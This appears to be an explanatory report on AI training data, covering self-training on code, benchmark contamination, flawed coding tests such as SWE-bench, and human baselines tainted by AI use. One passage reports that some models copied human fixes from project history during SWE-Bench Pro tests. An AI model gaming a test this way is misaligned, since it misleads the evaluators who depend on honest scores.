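In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four small models for five rounds on the models' own code, with no fresh human code. They kept 5,000 samples in each round. They compared using no filter, filtering by fixed rules (such as whether the code compiles), and filtering by the model's own rating of its code. The table gives the share of problems on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, that the models solved on the first attempt.

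| Model | Before | After, no filter | After, best fixed rule | After, best self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that repeated training needs an outside check, but the fixed rules they tried were outside checks and also failed. Self-rating did best for three of the four models on this benchmark, but on a second benchmark it did worse than no filter for three of the four. The filters' main weakness is probably that none of them tested whether the code gave the right answer, since code can compile and still do the wrong thing. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) also found that a code model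 deteriorated over ten generations of training on its predecessors' output.

Zhou and colleagues got the opposite result with a stricter check. Their 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete small computer games. In each round, they kept only the games that launched without errors, added them to 111 reference games, and retrained the original model on the combined set. On types of game it had not trained on, the share that launched without errors rose from 8.8% to 42.2% in three rounds.

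They then repeated the first round with a lenient check that accepted 887 of 888 games, most of them broken. The share stayed at 8.6%, whereas it had risen to 13.6% with the strict check. This isolates the effect of the check, but only for one round. The reference games and the fresh start each time probably also helped prevent the decline that Song and colleagues saw.

A game that launches cleanly may still not match its description. A separate judge, not used in training, counted the games that did both. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts. But the share of launched games that matched fell from more than half to about a third, because the model improved most at launching, which the filter checked.

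In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested how mistakes in the filter affect training. They trained a smaller model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems. Its score rose by 7.4 percentage points when all the solutions were correct, but by only 3.6 points when half were. Throwing away three-quarters of the correct solutions did no measurable harm as long as enough remained, so it is better for a filter to be too strict than too lenient.

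Training on unchecked code can also help, at least once. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model write one solution to each of about 10,000 problems, then trained it on those solutions without checking them. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models they tested improved.

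The solutions contained no new facts about programming. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training taught the model to avoid unlikely tokens where only one continuation is right, such as a variable's name, while still allowing a range of tokens where several approaches would work. They trained for only one round, so the result doesn't contradict the decline over five rounds. But it does show that training on unchecked, model-written code isn't always harmful.

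These experiments show what can go wrong in a closed loop and how a good check helps. But none of them trains a new model from scratch on public repositories that contain both human and AI code, so they don't show how much today's AI code affects the next large model.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

Models also learned programming from Stack Overflow, a public forum where people answer one another's questions. New questions there fell from 1.34 million in 2022 to 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. The July 2026 total was 99.3% below the March 2014 peak. The old threads remain available, but they don't cover software released after they were written.

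The loss seemed to matter little at first because it fell on questions about existing topics. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that these fell by 13.4% in the months after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. These figures imply that people had been asking about 43,000 questions of the second kind each month. The whole site received only 1,442 questions in July 2026, so questions that combine topics in new ways must since have fallen by more than 95%.

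Records of coding agents at work could replace some of this material. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) had the model GLM-4.6 attempt tasks from real pull requests up to four times each. It recorded every edit, error message and test result, and used both successful and failed attempts for training. The records show whether a fix worked, which a forum thread may not. But no person took part, so the records contain no expert's explanation of a problem the model couldn't solve.

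People's sessions with agents could contain such explanations, but many consist of brief instructions. On GitHub, 26% of people's review comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). There seems to be no published test of whether models learn as much from these sessions as from forum threads. Most sessions are also private, so the company that runs the agent may be able to train on them, but other developers can't. By contrast, anyone could read a Stack Overflow answer, and other programmers could correct it.

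## How do test questions leak into training data, and how far do they raise scores?

Test questions leak into training data mainly because most benchmarks are public and developers collect so much public text. A leak can leave a model's score unchanged or raise it by more than 20 points, depending largely on how often the questions appeared in the training data and what training came afterward. Low-value AI output probably adds reworded questions and worked answers, which the usual filters miss, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

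### Copies and solutions on the web

Anyone can download most benchmarks, so the simplest leak is an exact copy of the test in the training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for such leaks in four public base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval (programming tasks), 85% of OpenBookQA (a science quiz) and 80% of GSM8K (school math problems). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and almost nothing of the other two.

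ERNIE often wrote the questions in the test's order, and it reproduced a typo, "examble". Its training data therefore probably contained whole copies of the benchmarks, not just scattered pages that discussed them. The growth of AI text on the web doesn't explain this kind of leak.

Leaks also occur in post-training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported the model's score on that test. They have since fixed the error.

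Some tests leak because their makers built them from public text. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the right ending for a short passage, and many of the passages come from the advice site WikiHow. *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French-English models, describes a search for these passages in the training data of OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. For 19% of the WikiHow questions, the data contained the passage's last sentence followed by the correct ending. The smallest OLMo-2 model got 76.7% of those questions right, compared with 72.4% of all the WikiHow questions.

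Other pages give test questions with solutions. The Gaperon team found many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions on a study website, with answers and explanations. The site's pages entered OLMo-2's training data through the DCLM corpus, which uses crawls from before 2023, so chatbots can't have caused that leak. About 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in OLMo-2's training data, compared with 1% for OLMo-1. Some of these matches are weak evidence of a leak, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could come from any exam.

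### Quality filters that favor test questions

The increase from OLMo-1 to OLMo-2 may be partly due to a change of quality classifier. To test this, the Gaperon team hid 35 test items among 99,965 web pages from FineWeb. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K and ten from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each item was a separate document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution. The team then scored all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

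The DCLM classifier, which helped select OLMo-2's training data, ranked all 25 items from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5% of documents. If a developer kept only that top 5%, the items' share of the collection would rise twentyfold, from 0.025% to 0.5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank test items highly, but Gaperon's classifier did not seem to favor them.

The difference probably comes from the examples used to train the classifiers. DCLM's good examples, like Olmo 3's, include chatbot-style answers and Reddit explanations, which often resemble solved test items, with a short question, a direct answer and brief reasoning. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates educational value, and Gaperon's was trained on ratings of more general qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness.

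The experiment used only 35 items, so it can't give a precise rate for real corpora. The items were also unusually tidy, and a filter would probably score a leaked question lower on a cluttered forum page. Filtering can make existing leaks a larger share of the training data, though it doesn't create new ones. If developers also repeat their best pages, as Olmo 3's developers did up to seven times, the model may see a leaked question even more often.

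### Reworded questions

A test question can leak into training data in different words. One GSM8K problem is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. A page about a baker who makes 16 loaves, keeps three, gives away four and sells the rest for $2 each poses the same problem. Researchers call this kind of leak soft contamination.

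Spiesberger and colleagues searched for equivalents in about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, which included a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the post-training data:

1. A program converted every test item and training example into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
2. For each test item, the researchers took 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of examples in each of five datasets.
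3. An AI judge decided whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that the judge accepted.

They found at least one equivalent for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. They found none for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries.

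The MBPP result reflects the test as much as the training data. One of its tasks is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code is likely to contain. The CodeForces figure is more surprising but less certain, because the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly accepted 1% of candidates, 63% of test items would have at least one false match among 100 candidates. On 190 human-labeled pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-equivalent ones, before the second model's check. It also missed many real equivalents, and the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so the true share could still be higher.

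Standard filters remove few of these equivalents. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the methods that developers had reported for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, which mostly look for shared strings of text. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all of them combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, which makes the methods look worse than they would on raw text. But even on raw text, a search for shared wording would miss equivalents that are worded differently, such as the ones about the baker and the ducks.

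### What cheap AI output adds

A language model can reword a question and add a worked answer in seconds. A website owner can have a chatbot write a page of "100 Python interview questions", and many of the tasks will probably resemble those in MBPP. Text generated specifically for training may also leak test questions. If a developer has a model rewrite a page containing a test question as a tutorial, a table and a list of questions, one leak becomes three, possibly with none of the original wording. A model that has memorized a test, as ERNIE seems to have done, might also repeat its questions in text it writes for the next model.

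All of this is inference, because researchers have measured how many equivalents one corpus contains and how poorly filters catch them, but haven't reported how many of the equivalents a model wrote. Running the same search on crawls from 2021 and 2026 would help, especially if it separated human pages from AI pages. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that other developers' corpora contain more equivalents than Olmo 3's, because Olmo's pretraining data includes relatively little deliberately rephrased text.

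Developers check synthetic data for leaks, but often only for shared wording. Niklaus and colleagues looked for strings of ten words or tokens shared by their rewritten web pages and benchmark questions. In the worst case, 0.057% of the generated documents contained one. *CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic reasoning problems, reports almost no overlap with two difficult benchmarks when comparing strings of 8 and 13 words or tokens. These checks are good evidence against exact copies but little evidence against equivalent questions, because rephrasing is meant to change the wording.

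### How many copies does it take?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies to isolate the effect of the copies.

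Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test problems solved hardly more of them than models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to almost zero, regardless of the number of copies. The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics. Models this small could solve almost no MATH problems without the copies, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would have learned something from them.

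Test loss responded to much smaller doses than the scores did. For each number of copies, the researchers fitted a curve of the form:

loss = E + A × compute^(−α)

*E* is the irreducible error, the loss that a model would approach with unlimited computation. Its fitted value was 3.594 with no copies of the test in the training data and 0.0347 with 316 copies, or perplexities of about 36 and 1.04. With 316 copies and enough computation, a model would predict nearly every token of the test correctly. Even with a single copy, almost all the models reached a loss below 3.594, the fitted limit for clean data.

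Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as an advantage that even infinite computation on the clean data could not match. This is true of the fitted curve, but the curve extrapolates from tiny models trained on one web corpus. The number of test copies was also high relative to the amount of training. The largest model trained on about 7 billion tokens, and one copy of MATH has 1.4 million. To match that proportion in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a developer would have to include about 2,200 copies. At 316 copies, the test made up about 6% of the largest model's training text and, if the copies counted toward its total, about 65% of the smallest model's.

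Fresh data diluted the effect of the copies. The researchers trained some models on up to 16 times as much text while keeping the number of copies the same. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the copies became a smaller share of their training data.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similar effect. It lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for those that had seen more. In 14 of 17 cases, though, fine-tuning made the models better at predicting solutions to altered problems. Some models therefore got better at new problems even as their test loss rose, because they were forgetting the old answers.

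Models are also less likely to reproduce memorized solutions when they choose words at random. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorized solution a probability of 99%. If it always picks the most probable token, it will reproduce the solution perfectly. If it draws tokens according to their probabilities, it has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens and only a 2% chance of reproducing 400. A model that can work out the solution can recover from an unexpected word, but one that has only memorized it may not. In the experiment, switching to random drawing roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

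### Inflation that fades and returns

The effect of an old leak might fade as a model goes on to train on trillions of other tokens. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this with four existing models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They continued pretraining each model on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests mixed into the first 2 billion. For comparison, they also trained a version of each model without the copies.

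The contaminated models' scores rose sharply while they were training on the copies, but by the end of pretraining their lead over the clean models had almost disappeared. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the official training questions for GSM8K or MBPP, which do not include the test questions. In most cases, the contaminated models then scored more than 2 points higher than the clean ones, and in one case about 4 points higher. The leaked material had apparently stayed in the models with little effect on their scores until training on similar questions made it useful again.

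The kind of post-training made a difference:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on worked solutions gave the contaminated models an advantage only on the leaked tests. On similar tests without leaks, they did hardly better than the clean models, so the advantage was false. It also tended to be larger in larger models.
- **Reinforcement learning**, with rewards mainly for correct answers, also gave the contaminated models a smaller advantage on tests that had not leaked. As models got larger, more of the advantage carried over.

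The evidence for a real benefit from reinforcement learning is weaker in mathematics than in programming. The unleaked mathematics test, GSM-Plus, consists of altered GSM8K questions, so a model that remembered the original duck problem might find the altered one easier without being better at arithmetic. HumanEval, the unleaked programming test, doesn't have this weakness. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked questions helped partly because they were good training material and used the same prompt as the final test.

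The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if two versions of a model both score around 60%, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points, not counting chance differences between training runs. A gap of 2 points in one model would be weak evidence, so the main evidence for the effect is that it appears in most of the models tested.

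### When a higher score reflects real learning

People use benchmark scores to predict how well a model will handle new tasks. A model that has memorized that the duck owner earns $18 will get the leaked question right but fail a version in which the ducks lay 20 eggs and the answer is $26, so its higher score is misleading. A model that learned the method from the same question can solve both versions, so at least part of its gain is real. That gain means more if it extends to mathematics in general than if it extends only to new word problems of this kind.

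Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material from one half only. The material was either exact copies or equivalents written for the experiment, with step-by-step answers by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training material | Before | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
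|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, newly written equivalents | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

When trained on exact copies of MBPP tasks, the model mostly memorized them, improving by 17 points on the tasks it had seen and by only 2 on the others. When trained on equivalents, it improved by 9 points on the tasks whose equivalents it had seen and by 7 on the others. On MuSR, either kind of material raised scores by about 20 points on both halves of the test, so the model must have learned something about solving such puzzles. Claude's worked answers probably contributed, since answers from a better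 teacher model raised scores further. Training on text that was only similar in meaning to the test items barely helped on MuSR or MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the typical result "shallow generalization" because the model improved on unseen items from the same benchmark but mostly not on related benchmarks. But the evidence that the learning was shallow is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance, and the one for ZebraLogic tests science instead of logic. HumanEval is a much closer match for MBPP, and the model trained on MBPP equivalents improved on it by 12 points, which looks like the effect of ordinary programming practice.

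In another experiment, meant to imitate a realistic amount of contamination, three models were fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, including four equivalents of each question in one half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. For the Olmo model, part of the gap arose because the version trained on clean data got worse during fine-tuning.

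The experiments probably used a higher rate of equivalents than most benchmarks would have in real training data. The rate, four equivalents of each test item per 10,000 training examples, came from MBPP, whose simple tasks are unusually common. MuSR had no natural equivalents. Even for MBPP, one training example must often count as equivalent to several test items, because otherwise equivalents of the roughly 420 items in the experiment would make up about 17% of the corpus. In the MuSR experiment, each question had its own equivalents, which together made up 5% of the training examples.

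Gaperon's developers deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. A model with 8 billion parameters needed a mixture containing about 16% test data to match the average score of Qwen-2-7B, a leading model of similar size. Its score on CareQA, a medical test left out of the mixture, also rose, from 39.4% to 56.3%, while its scores on three other omitted tests changed little. The model may have learned medical facts from the exams in the mixture, or just become better at answering exam questions. When the mixture contained more test data, an AI judge rated the model's stories as less coherent and original, a decline that the benchmark scores did not reveal.

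### Do leaks change which model looks best?

If a leak raises every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares the rankings of 47 public models on the original and reworded questions of four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when leaks gave half the models an advantage of about 16 percentage points on half the questions.

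The researchers also examined versions of Llama 2 that another team had deliberately contaminated. Models fine-tuned on the original test questions did about 19 points better on them than on reworded ones, after a correction for difficulty. Models fine-tuned on the reworded questions showed no gap, because they had memorized the rewording. Their contamination showed up only in a comparison with newly written questions, where the gap was 33 points. *CleanScore* (2026) likewise cautions that finding no gap with paraphrased questions mainly rules out an advantage tied to the original wording. Xiao and Cheng therefore repeated their ranking with newly written questions and still found a correlation of 0.972.

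Their public models are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Qin and colleagues tested four newer base models and found that leakage varied widely. When they counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The two models with the least leakage lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. This adjustment is too harsh on leaked questions it detects, because ERNIE could probably have answered many of them without the leak. But it misses any leaked questions that the model didn't write out in full.

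Even a leak that doesn't change how models rank can distort other comparisons. If every model gains 10 points from leaked questions, people may wrongly conclude that models have overtaken human experts, whose scores did not rise, or that this year's models are much better than those from before the leak.

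## How do evaluators find leaked tests and replace them?

Evaluators can search the training data for leaked questions or look for signs of a leak in a model's behavior. Both approaches often miss reworded questions, so test makers also try to prevent leaks by keeping questions secret, writing new ones, or choosing problems that nobody has solved.

### Searching the training data

Evaluators usually search for long stretches of text that appear in both a training document and a test item, because short phrases often match by chance. Spiesberger and colleagues report that GPT-3's developers looked for matches of 13 words or tokens in a row, and GPT-4's developers looked for matches of 50 characters.

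One task in the programming test MBPP reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." The sentence has 58 characters, so a search for 50 matching characters in a row would find an exact copy. If a page used "unroll" instead of "flatten", the longest matching stretch would be only 31 characters, and the search would miss it.

The equivalent that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data is even less similar. It is a working program whose notes describe the input as "A list that may contain other lists" and the output as "A flattened list of all elements". These notes never share more than two words in a row with the task, even if the variable name "nested_list" counts as two words. A search for "nested list" would find the program, but also a huge number of harmless pages about programming.

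Test makers can also put a canary string in their files, which is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string from its first half, its training data almost certainly contained it. But the string gives no protection if developers don't search for it, and a search will miss any question that somebody copied into a blog post without it.

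### Testing the model

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, but they can test its model. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several methods that reorder or reword a benchmark's questions. A simple version of the reordering test works as follows:

1. Measure how well the model predicts the questions in their published order.
2. Shuffle the questions 99 times and measure each new order.
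3. Check whether the model predicts the published order best. If the order is arbitrary and the model has never seen it, the chance of this is 1 in 100.

This test can detect a copy of the whole file, but not questions that leaked one at a time. Evaluators also need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which many companies don't reveal.

A rewording test compares a model's results on the original questions with its results on paraphrases. It can therefore miss a model that trained on paraphrases, as Xiao and Cheng found.

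Comparing the old questions with newly written equivalents avoids this problem, provided that both sets are equally difficult. But it can miss a leak that makes the model better only at that kind of question. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of the MuSR puzzles, its score rose just as much on the other half. The model would probably have done just as well on new puzzles of the same kind, even if it had not become better at reasoning in general. A negative result on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

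### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability. It has 500 tasks, each based on a GitHub issue in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the issue and the old code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removing the flawed ones.

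In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- **Tests that were too narrow (49 tasks).** These rejected correct fixes that differed in some detail. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentioned.
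- **Tests that were too wide (26 tasks).** These checked for features that the task description hadn't asked for.
- **Other flaws (7 tasks).**

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model had trouble with. Still, the 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, no clean model could score above 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

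The research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it publishes its own results. The page also gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks contain errors, which looks too low given the audit. Brand and Denain rated the contamination risk as high in a review for Epoch AI.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini recited parts of one task and its fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have revealed them to the models, so a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model remembered, so we can't tell from the audit how far contamination raised scores.

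Flawed tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass, while an equally able model that wasn't trained on it will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which version of the software introduced the parameter.

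OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and retracted its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

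If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. In other cases, the model may have guessed or memorized an unstated requirement.

### Private tests

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tries to solve both problems with FrontierCode, a private test that grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the code. Passing the usual tests doesn't ensure that a maintainer would. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and would have rejected many of them.

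*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, the 150 tasks in the first version took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

For each task, the maintainer lists requirements that a fix must meet and other qualities that earn points. A fix that fails any requirement scores zero. Some checks are automatic, such as running the tests the model wrote on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. An AI model can adapt the maintainer's tests to the names used in the fix, so that a correct fix doesn't fail because it uses different names from the ones the tests expected but the task never stated. AI judges grade qualities such as readability.

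The maintainers therefore don't read each fix themselves, so the score depends on how well their written criteria and the AI judges predict what they would accept. Some criteria are also debatable. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 failed one task because of how it printed a long warning message. Its code worked but could have caused trouble if somebody later changed where warnings go.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more strict requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. The projects are public, so models may have trained on the original fixes, but the maintainers' reference solution differs from the original fix in 80% of tasks, which should make memorized fixes less useful.

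Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check them. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes its own model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

SWE-2 scored only 23.9% on FrontierCode 2.0, down from its score on the older test. Kimi K3, the Chinese model on which SWE-2 is based, fell just as far, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks may be too hard for both models, so SWE-2's drop doesn't establish that Cognition had tuned it to the older test.

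Private questions can also leak through use. To test a commercial model, evaluators usually have to send the questions to the company that runs it. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times on each of the 150 tasks at every available level of reasoning effort, which would mean 3,000 runs for a model with four levels. Evaluators can ask the company not to keep the questions, but they can't easily check that it does as they ask. There seem to be no public figures on how quickly questions leak this way. Even without a leak, a private test can become less informative if a developer repeatedly picks whichever version of its model scores best on it.

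### New questions

Evaluators can instead keep adding questions written after a model's knowledge cutoff. SWE-rebench, for example, is a regularly updated benchmark similar to SWE-bench. The questions are new only to models with earlier cutoffs. A model whose training data ends in 2025 can't have been trained on a question published in March 2026, but Claude Fable 5.1, whose cutoff is June 2026, could have been. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so evaluators have to run older models on them before they can measure progress.

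*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a "living benchmark" for theoretical physics. In 63 problems, the model has to derive a published result. In another 43, it has to work out what happens when the conditions of a theory change, so remembering the published result isn't enough. Without access to outside material, five models scored between 49% and 68% on the first set and between 19% and 74% on the second.

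A system called FormulaForest constructs the problems and their solutions, which should make new editions cheaper than tests written by hand. But developers can also train models on its output. Doing so raised a Qwen model's score on FrontierScience, a separate OpenAI benchmark, from 61% to 72%. A developer could therefore train a model for the next edition without seeing any of its questions. Some of the improvement would probably be real learning, but the score could overstate how well the model handles other kinds of physics.

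### Unpublished and unsolved problems

Researchers can also supply unpublished problems from their own work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 of these from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. Many contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers, for example from five dimensions to four, so that the old answer no longer applied.

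GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50 for a total of $116. Writing the problems cost far more, since one contributor needed about a day just to adapt and redo a calculation. The result has several weaknesses:

- Each model took the test only once under each set of conditions. By chance alone, 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%.
- Some contributors used AI tools to help solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked.
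- Several of the experts' own solutions were wrong. The researchers first marked Astra's answers to these problems as incorrect, then found that the model was right.
- The problems are now public, so future models may train on them.

Secrecy makes errors in a test harder to find, because fewer people check the answers. CritPt, another physics test, has 71 unpublished challenges from more than 50 researchers, according to Epoch AI. Models have scored lower on CritPt than on TheoPhysEval, although Chandra and colleagues think their own problems are more advanced on average. Grading errors may explain part of the difference. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade models' answers and found that some leading physics tests were broken and that models had nearly reached the maximum score on them.

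Evaluators can avoid leaked answers by testing models on unsolved problems, but only until somebody solves them. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the test needs no answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, a complete run can cost up to $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Success on such a test is good evidence of exceptional ability, but the test can't distinguish between models that solve none.

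### Answers found during a test

Even if nothing leaked into the training data, a model with web access may find the answer during the test. Programming tests have another weakness, because a copy of a project can include its later history, which contains the human fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from this history.

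On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI keeps models from looking up the fix by blocking network access and deleting all project history after the date of the issue. These precautions can't stop a model from reproducing a fix it memorized in training. They also make a test less realistic, since programmers and scientists normally look things up.

Chandra and colleagues therefore tested each model with and without web search. Without it, the models worked in isolated environments, and an automated check of their activity found no escapes. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with web search and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. So both models must have known much of the relevant literature from training, and copied answers can't explain most of their success.

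Models sometimes did worse with web search. Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper for one problem and used the paper's starting values instead of those in the question, a mistake it didn't make without web access. GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it, mainly because an early sign error carried through a set of linked problems. With one run per condition, such differences could be due to chance.

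The comparison will be harder to repeat because later models with web access may be able to look up some of the answers. One solution appeared in print after the experiments, and Chandra and colleagues expect others to follow.

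## Are human baselines and human ratings still human?

Even if a test hasn't leaked, comparing a model's score with a human baseline is misleading if the people who set the baseline secretly used AI. On the better survey platforms, most participants apparently still answer short surveys themselves. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the site that popularized paid online research, AI has probably contaminated a large part of the data. For skilled work, the problem is that many programmers no longer want to work without AI, even for pay.

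### What human data is for

Researchers use human data in three ways when they judge models:

- **Baselines** measure a mixture of people and models if some of the participants use AI.
- **Ratings and labels** record people's judgments, such as which of two answers is clearer. A rater who asks a chatbot passes on the chatbot's preference instead.
- **Samples of writing or opinion** record how people write and what they think. If AI wrote part of the sample, a model compared with it will seem more human than it is.

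Hidden AI use also undermines a standard quality check. Researchers tend to trust ratings more when raters agree, but two raters who consult the same chatbot may agree even when it is wrong.

### How hidden AI use shifts a result

Suppose people score 60% on a test unaided and 80% with AI, and 40% of the sample uses AI secretly. The "human" baseline is then:

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 80% = 68%

A model that scores 65% does better than unaided people but appears to do worse. Removing some of the AI users only partly corrects this. If evaluators find and remove half of them, 60 unaided people and 20 AI users remain from every 100 recruits, and the baseline is still too high, at 65%.

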